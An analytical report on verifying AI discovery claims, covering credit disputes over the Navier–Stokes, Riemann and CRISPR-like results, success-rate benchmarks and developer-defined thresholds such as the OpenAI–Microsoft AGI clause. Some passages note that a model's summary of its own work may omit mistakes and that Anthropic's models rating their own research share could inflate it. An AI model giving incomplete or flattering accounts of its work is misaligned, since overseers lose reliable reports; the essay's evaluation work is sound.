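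The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt has tried something close to this. In a paper on an open problem that he says GPT-5 solved without human help, he labelled each paragraph as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* praises the openness but objects that labelling takes a lot of time and that human and AI input can't always be clearly separated. For example, a person who picks the best of five AI drafts has influenced a paragraph without writing any of it. Saving complete transcripts automatically would be less work than labelling, and evaluators could judge for themselves who contributed what.

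Few researchers will disclose their use of AI voluntarily. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of 75,000 papers in which about 0.1% disclosed any use of AI, although 70% of journals had policies that required it. It is hard to believe that the other 99.9% were all done without AI. Lu and colleagues blame the incentives, since researchers who disclose AI use risk stigma and gain nothing.

### How OpenAI's staff directed the Navier–Stokes agents

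OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of its Navier–Stokes proof, but not a full record. On 1 September 2026, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set agents running on a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few other well-known ones. Some groups of agents received the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem in which the fluid always moves smoothly, and others received the versions in which smooth motion breaks down.

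The researchers also included easier problems. One was whether the motion of a fluid without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe, can break down. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and found that it can, even with no outside force.

Because of this result, the researchers considered Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler solution, and later switched them to a further trained version of the model. They also encouraged groups to try different approaches. After some time they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

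On Tian and Narayanan's scale, people supplied the problem and the agents solved it in an automated workflow. By OpenAI's account, the insights that Codex collected came from the agents, so the researchers may have contributed no mathematics. But they did the work of a good research director, who notices which project is going well, gives it more staff and makes sure that the teams talk to each other. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes "autonomous AI agents under their direction", which is about right.

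OpenAI could test how much this direction mattered by running the agents again without the Euler solution or the shared insights. That would be expensive. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

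### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Alpöge worked much more closely with the AI system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov limited how many solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial with a zero repeated k times at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most d/k solutions. But the method uses derivatives to confirm that the zeros repeat, and this doesn't work for whole numbers.

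Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), a repost of a news article, instead credits Claude with the chain and says Alpöge expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Both describe the same four-page note, which isn't an adequate record if two readers can't agree on who had the central idea.

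Alpöge gives Claude generous credit, writing that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He based his account of Claude's parts of the argument on a machine-written summary, and he says Claude compiled the note's timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. A model's description of its own work can leave out mistakes that its user corrected, so an evaluator would need the transcripts.

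On Tian and Narayanan's scale, this was an extended collaboration on a problem that people had supplied. Claude's partner, Alpöge, was also unusually well prepared. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge, who has a mathematics doctorate from Princeton, said after leaving Harvard that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. The finished proof doesn't show whether Claude would have succeeded with a less expert partner.

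An earlier result gives some indication. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude produced 31 million tokens in two sessions. Sumner could hardly have supplied the mathematical ideas, so the credit for them belongs to Claude and the earlier work it built on. But the result was a much smaller advance than a full proof, so it doesn't show that Alpöge's direction was unnecessary.

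### Buckmaster and Alpöge against OpenAI

Before the Riemann proof, Alpöge had spent most of a year working on fluid equations with Tristan Buckmaster as a personal project. They used Claude, Codex and other AI tools to extend a line of research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom Buckmaster credits with the basic ideas. By 22 August 2026 they had a proof, checked in Lean, that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They released it the evening before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

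Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed into a research direction it learned about from his work with Alpöge, and whether their private material in Codex had played a part. He has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pushed him to drop Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI's staff first told the pair that the model had needed very little human input, and he learned about the team behind it only during a call.

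OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that it accessed no specific user data. It acknowledged that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. It also says it offered them a joint announcement and offered to show them all its prompts. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times.

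The two sides also disagree about how similar the work is. Sam Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Scientific American reports that Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

OpenAI doesn't dispute that a rumour about the pair's work prompted its effort. Altman said, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Even a vague rumour is valuable, because a company is more willing to spend millions of dollars on a problem if it believes somebody has just solved it. So OpenAI didn't choose the problem independently, even if it produced its proof without using the pair's work.

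### The Copenhagen group and Anthropic

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a repeating DNA pattern next to the enzyme's gene. The pattern resembles one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases in a huge database. Some 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, which Anthropic narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent then noticed the repeats. The biologists had supplied only a broad aim, so Claude had more say in what to investigate than it did in the Riemann proof. But The Irish Times' *Did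 Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report didn't give the precise prompts, and a single extra sentence could have pointed the agents toward repeats.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but he told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". His team had regularly used Claude for code and manuscripts over the past three years, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models.

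Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists have no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims to have discovered only what lies beside it, and Mestre says his group found that more than a year ago.

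Both sides could be right. Apparently nobody had published the system before, but if Mestre's account is correct, some scientists already knew about it. Its importance is also uncertain, because nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results preliminary and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

### Why independence is so hard to prove

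Both companies deny looking at the researchers' work, and access logs could in principle confirm this. Indirect influence through training is much harder to rule out. OpenAI considers it unlikely but "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products helped improve its models. A conversation still contains the mathematics after the mathematician's name is removed to protect their privacy.

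Searching the training data for the researchers' own sentences wouldn't be conclusive, because the same idea can be written in completely different words. When Liu and colleagues disguised published papers, they allowed at most 2% of the six-word sequences in each disguised version to match the original. AutoResearchClaw's check, which compares wording, caught only 85 of the 380.

Similar results don't prove copying either. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have started from the same published papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as Buckmaster and Alpöge did. Two groups that search the same gene databases thoroughly may also notice the same pattern.

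The best test would be to repeat the work with a version of the model whose training ended before the researchers shared their ideas. If the older version also found the result, it can't have needed their data. If it failed, the question would remain open, because older models are usually weaker. The dates make this test difficult in both disputes. OpenAI says it had been training its internal model since 28 August, after Buckmaster and Alpöge had obtained their Euler proof, and the two had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. A version of Claude from before Mestre's group began using it would be about three years old and probably far too weak for the search.

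Account settings are easier to check. Axios reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. An evaluator could find out what kind of account a researcher had and which datasets the developer trained on, but most of that evidence would have to come from the developer.

Researchers can more easily prove what they knew and when. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Lean check dates their Euler proof, and Mestre's group could look to its old drafts and laboratory notes, which might show that it found the repeats before Anthropic did. That would hold even if nobody ever finds out whether the group's conversations with Claude contributed to Anthropic's discovery.

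## Does one discovery show that a system can make discoveries?

One correct, new result shows that an AI system can make a discovery. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such a result "an existence proof". But a laboratory deciding whether to use the system also needs to know how often it succeeds, which could be once in two attempts or once in ten thousand.

### The missing denominator

Suppose a system can solve 1% of open problems, and its developer tries it on 300 of them. The chance that it fails on every one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, so

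chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The developer has a 95% chance of getting at least one solution to announce, and on average will get three. A far better system that solves 95% of open problems would have the same chance after trying just one. If the developer announces one solution without disclosing the failures, outsiders can't tell which kind of system it has.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements that report only successes "a numerator without a denominator". They build on a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao, who complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". For example, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on 1 August, but Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems the company had paid to attempt without getting a solution.

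*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes AI tools that can do some research tasks, at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. An announcement of one theorem omits most of these amounts, as well as the number of attempts.

A low success rate matters more when each failure is expensive. If each attempt at a theorem costs $300 and 1% succeed, a solution costs $30,000 on average, and checking the proofs in Lean adds almost nothing. That could be a bargain for an important theorem. But if a system proposes 100 drugs and only one works, a laboratory has to pay to test the other 99 as well.

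### A fixed list of open problems

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős counts a model's successes against a fixed number of attempts. Before any model ran, Thomas Bloom chose 68 open conjectures, each important enough that a person could publish a solution in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, and it must submit a proof or disproof in Lean.

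GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 2.9%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. With so few successes, luck has a large effect. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of success rates that fit such a result reasonably well:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 2/68, n is 68, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives a range from about 1% to 10%. A model with Astra's 2.9% rate would solve none of the 68 about 13% of the time, so the other models' zero scores alone don't prove that they are worse.

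Epoch AI also made many further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying harnesses. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

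All these attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, or about $10,000 per solution. Someone told only that Astra had solved five of the 68 problems would overestimate what it can do for $300 a problem, so Epoch AI still gives its score as 3%.

The repeated attempts also show that Astra's chance of success varies from problem to problem. It solved two problems every time, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others. The calculation with 300 problems still works if the developer picks the problems at random, but 300 attempts at a single problem might all fail. The six successes on problem 74 are good evidence of real ability, especially because Adamczewski and Bloom think they contain three different arguments.

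Even a fixed budget can be exceeded if the evaluator uses the wrong prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the benchmark, so the harness used those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved problem 1 in that run, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this success from the score. Including it would have made the score three out of 68, or 4.4%.

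The score may still understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

### Easier problems, higher rates

A random sample of conjectures gives a very different rate. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen recent mathematics papers. They gave these to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the unsolved ones to a stronger version of Sol, and those still unsolved to a version of Astra. The median cost was under $2 per conjecture in each round.

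The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, covering 62.5% of the sample. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each proposal and accepted 84% of them. No experts checked the proposals, so the share of the sample solved correctly could be much lower. But even if half of the 125 proposals were wrong, that share would still be about ten times Astra's score on Bloom's list.

Most of the difference probably comes from the problems, though the models in this study also didn't have to write their proofs in Lean. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds were "off-the-shelf", meaning they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. One counterexample to a conjecture in number theory was the trivial group, which has a single element. The mathematicians who made the conjecture probably meant to exclude it and forgot to say so. A success rate therefore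 means little unless the evaluator also says who chose the problems and how.

### Questions with hidden answers

The First Proof project uses questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not published, so evaluators know that each question has an answer and that no model can have read it. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten such questions from their own research in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could try them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten.

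AI systems collectively solved at least six of the problems, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. But the organisers found some answers nearly impossible to check, and they couldn't always tell how much people had helped.

The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Contributors supplied ten new questions with proofs of at most eight pages. They promised not to work for AI companies during the project, and to show the questions to an AI system only if its provider kept no data. Each of the four systems had 24 hours to answer all the questions, with no human help. The organisers labelled the answers with animal names to hide which system wrote them. Thirty expert mathematicians then graded the answers, with two or three referees for each.

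For seven of the ten questions, at least one system gave a passing answer. The best single system got "six or seven" basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. One answer impressed the referees by taking a different approach from the human proof, but no system made much progress on a question in metric geometry. The referees found that the systems tended to explain routine steps in detail and skip over the hardest ones. Several answers to one question copied phrases and labels from the contributor's earlier paper without citing it.

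In the third round, in October, the organisers gave negative marks for wrong answers, so a system scored higher by leaving a question blank than by answering it wrongly. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, working on its own, solved seven of the ten new questions for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that calls several models, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run, solved none and cost about $2,000. A fourth round is due in January 2027.

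Seven out of ten is strong evidence that Astra's mathematical ability isn't limited to a few lucky successes. But ten questions are a small sample, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%. First Proof's organisers also choose questions with short proofs that somebody has already found, so the questions are probably easier than the problems on Bloom's list. In the second round, they made the test harder by first checking that several leading models couldn't solve the questions within 30 minutes. The score therefore isn't an estimate of the share of all research questions that Astra can answer.

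OpenAI and Anthropic donate to First Proof. The organisers say they use none of the money to pay the editorial board. They publish the answers, referee reports and system logs so that others can check the grading.

### Research without a clear finish line

A mathematical problem specifies what counts as a solution, but in much of science, researchers also have to decide which experiments would answer the question and when the evidence is good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this, using the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on.

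For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had searched the literature, repaired their software and run hundreds of experiments successfully. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying a different approach. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the two questions.

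Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. A system that succeeds 30% of the time would fail twice in a row about half the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Newer models may do better. Still, the logs are more informative than the two scores because they show where the work went wrong.

Blind peer review would avoid some of this bias, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. The team behind an earlier system, the AI Scientist-v2, disclosed that it had submitted three papers to a conference workshop and that one scored high enough for acceptance. Luck also plays a large part in reviewing. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half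 of the accepted papers.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and said it had posed about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts belong to 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. The last two counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

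| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| A published family of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

None of these percentages is quite a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The other 3,600 or so problems may therefore include minor successes as well as failures. OpenAI deserves credit for giving the total, but an evaluator would also need to know which problems the model failed on and what it tried. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the families.

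They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. Some of the results depend on others in the release. For example, one paper argues that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two of the other new results, so an error in either would undermine it.

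Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the breakthroughs as "confirmed" by the mathematicians who advise OpenAI, but International Business Times reports that the group hasn't endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, because Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group's job is to advise on how to present and release results.

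One of the most important results has much better support. The model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, and outsiders have repeated the Lean check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November also implies this result. But OpenAI says the model's proof didn't come from the standard procedure, which used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, so it is weak evidence of what the model can do in three hours.

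OpenAI also said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

Bloom chose the problems on his list before OpenAI's release, which makes the list a useful comparison. By 29 October, somebody had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through the release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That 25% is far above Astra's 3%, which suggests that OpenAI's unreleased model is considerably stronger. But the 25% isn't a benchmark score, because Epoch AI didn't control the budget or the number of attempts.

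### Training a model on the past

Another test, suggested by Demis Hassabis, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The advantage is that physicists already know the discovery was important and that a person could make it with the evidence of the time.

The choice of year matters a lot. By 1911 Einstein had already published a prediction that gravity bends light, although his figure was half the correct value. A system trained on texts up to 1905 would have much more left to discover.

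Researchers have tried easier versions of this test. In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a simple language model on summaries of materials science papers published up to a chosen year. They used it to rank materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity. Over the next five years, scientists studied the model's top 50 choices about eight times as often as randomly chosen materials. This result counts all 50 choices, including any that nobody went on to study. But predicting what scientists will study is much easier than inventing a theory of gravity.

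Researchers in Zurich have built Ranke-4B, a set of language models for historical research, and trained the one with the earliest cutoff only on texts up to 1913. These models learned from about 80 billion tokens, fewer than OpenAI's agents wrote while working on Navier–Stokes. If such a model failed to discover general relativity, it could easily be because it had too little training text.

A success could be misleading too, because later knowledge can leak into the training data. A scan of a book from 1900 may include a preface from 1950, and a library may list a revised edition under its original date. Developers also usually use modern examples to train a model to answer questions, and those examples can contain modern ideas. An evaluator could look for leaks by asking the model about the First World War, but a model that can't answer might still have been trained on a page about relativity.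 Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1911 wouldn't work, because its training has already shaped how it approaches the problem.

The evaluator can also give away the answer. A physicist who asks the system whether gravity could be a curvature of space and time has supplied the central idea. If the system writes a thousand theories of gravity, an evaluator who picks the one that resembles Einstein's is using knowledge that nobody had in 1911. The system should therefore have to choose its best theory before anyone compares it with the right answer. The test should also cover many historical discoveries, since one success would again leave the success rate unknown.

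Tests on recent discoveries avoid the shortage of old texts, as do blind prediction contests such as CASP. Adamczewski and Bloom propose comparing future models only on problems that were still open when the models' training data ended. As of 29 October, the latest published cut-off among the models Epoch AI had evaluated was June 2026, when all 68 problems were still open. However, evaluators usually have to take the developer's word for the cut-off date.

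## Can outsiders verify a threshold that the developer defined?

Outsiders can verify that a system has crossed a developer's threshold only if they know exactly what the threshold is and can see the evidence. For almost seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and for most of that time the public didn't know how the contract defined AGI.

### AGI as a contract term

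In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI wrote at the time that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

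The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, using an economic definition that no existing test fully covers.

Under the companies' later agreement, made in 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The news site The Information reported this in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the economic definition, so a system would apparently have had to meet both.

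The profit test makes more sense as a contract term than as a measure of intelligence. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its earliest investors everything they were due. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so under this test AGI was years away, however capable its models became.

An accountant could check whether OpenAI had made $100 billion, but the reported threshold is the *ability* to make it, and assessing that requires a forecast. If a new model earned $10 billion in its first year, one evaluator could project that it would reach the target in ten years, while another could expect competitors to soon force OpenAI to cut its prices.

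Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one impressive model.

### A panel without names

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also reduced what Microsoft could lose. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again.

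| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
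| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Not mentioned |

Under the October terms, OpenAI still had a strong reason to declare AGI. If it owed Microsoft 20% of $50 billion in yearly revenue (invented figures), a verified declaration would have saved it $10 billion a year. The panel protected Microsoft against a declaration made to avoid those payments.

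But outsiders couldn't judge how good the protection was. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* asked who would be on the panel, who would choose them and how they would decide. A week after the deal, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no public information on who would be on the panel or how they would decide, and no clear definition of AGI. Earlier that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called claiming an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

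In a February 2026 joint statement, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They didn't specify either one. The companies named no panel members or criteria in their announcements from October to April, and no list of either seems to have been published elsewhere.

### What survived the April agreement

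In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the new terms in matching words. Under these terms, OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Most commentators took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, including Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that follows the company. They are clearly right about the payments, which now have an end date and a cap that don't depend on AGI. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) goes further and reports that the panel no longer exists.

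That is probably true, but the companies' announcements don't confirm it, because they don't mention AGI, the panel or the research methods. Only someone who has read the full contract can know whether the October term on research methods is still in force. If it is, the panel could still be needed before the end of 2030.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, attributes the renegotiation that ended the clause to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared might break their existing contract. No one had tried the panel and found that it didn't work, so nobody knows whether it could have reached a verdict.

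The new terms also make an AGI claim by OpenAI weaker evidence, because OpenAI can now make one more freely. At Astra's launch in September, Greg Brockman avoided saying whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Declaring it would have brought in the panel and put billions of dollars at stake under the October terms, but under the April terms, as published, it would have had no effect on the payments to Microsoft.

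### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has also set itself more specific targets. In October 2025, Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an AI system able to assist with research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a more capable one by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first deadline.

OpenAI defines its automated research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a good researcher several days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. This is a fairly modest claim, since a human intern also gets well-defined tasks and a supervisor. But Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements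 and published the result.

Gear Live adds that OpenAI's evidence is mostly about spending. One figure, 3.1 "agent-workdays", measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Heavy use is some evidence of ability, because researchers presumably wouldn't keep giving work to useless agents. But an agent also uses more computing when it needs four attempts at a task instead of one.

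A more useful figure comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which reports that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition allows human direction, so this doesn't refute its claim. But that direction could mean choosing a task on Monday and reading the result on Thursday, or correcting the agent every hour, and only the first would save a laboratory much time.

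If outsiders chose a hundred research tasks of two or three days each and the system failed most of them, the result would cast doubt on OpenAI's claim. But OpenAI could still call the system an intern if it finished 40, because the definition doesn't set a minimum success rate.

### Anthropic's index

On 17 September, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

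A biased rater could inflate the index. Suppose Claude really leads a share p of the tasks. The rater misses a share m of those tasks, and wrongly credits Claude with a share f of the tasks that people lead. Then

measured share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If m is 10% and f is 20%, a rater would report a true share of 9% as 26%. But the same rater would have reported about 20% in February even if Claude had led nothing, and Anthropic's figure for February was below 1%. A constant bias of this size therefore can't explain the rise.

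However, the bias could have grown between February and August. If people clearly led most of the work in February, that work was easy to rate. By August, people and Claude may have been sharing many more tasks, and a rater is most likely to be too generous when work is shared. An external evaluator could have human researchers and another developer's model re-rate samples from both months. If they gave Claude the lead in far fewer August tasks than the original ratings did, that would be strong evidence against the index.

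The percentage also depends on which tasks are counted. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks and Claude leads 26. If Claude then runs another 100 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have done, it leads 126 of 200 tasks, or 63%, although people lead as many as before.

### Anthropic's acceleration test

Anthropic's other measure is a test for danger, based on whether AI progress has become twice as fast and stayed that way. That speed would leave less time to find and fix problems with each new system.

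The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy gave a numerical form of a similar test. AI would have to make as much progress in one year as it had made in an average two years between 2018 and 2024. The policy measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth in one would be

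35 × 35 = 1,225

or roughly a thousandfold.

The pace alone doesn't show what caused it. If a developer triples its computing budget and its models start to improve twice as fast, AI may have contributed very little. A shortage of chips could hide a real contribution by AI. Outsiders can follow the scores of released models, but they usually don't know how much computing went into each one or who had the ideas behind it. The claim would fail if the pace soon fell back, or if extra computing and staff explained the change. Anthropic would also have to specify how long the faster pace must last to count as "sustained".

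The index and the acceleration test can give very different impressions. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as ever. The whole project would be faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Claude would have to do half of the work to double the speed, assuming that the tasks are sequential and equally long and that Claude does nothing extra. Additional experiments could raise the figure. Still, a 26% share is compatible with a speedup well below twofold, and Anthropic had apparently not declared this threshold crossed by early October.

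| | OpenAI's research intern | Anthropic's index | Anthropic's acceleration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a few days | The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | AI progress becomes twice as fast and stays so |
| Instrument | Mostly spending and the amount of work given to agents | Ratings of research work | The pace of progress compared with an earlier period |
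| Who rated it | OpenAI | Anthropic's models | Anthropic |
| What outsiders can see | OpenAI's published figures | The percentages and Anthropic's description of them | Released models, but not what caused their improvement |
| What would count against it | Frequent failure on tasks that outsiders choose | Much lower ratings from independent raters | A brief speed-up, or one that extra computing explains |

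### Vague wording and the wrong measure

Vagueness and bad measurement are different problems for a threshold, though they often occur together. "Under human direction" is vague because two honest evaluators could read the same logs and disagree about whether a system qualifies. OpenAI could fix this by stating how much human help is allowed.

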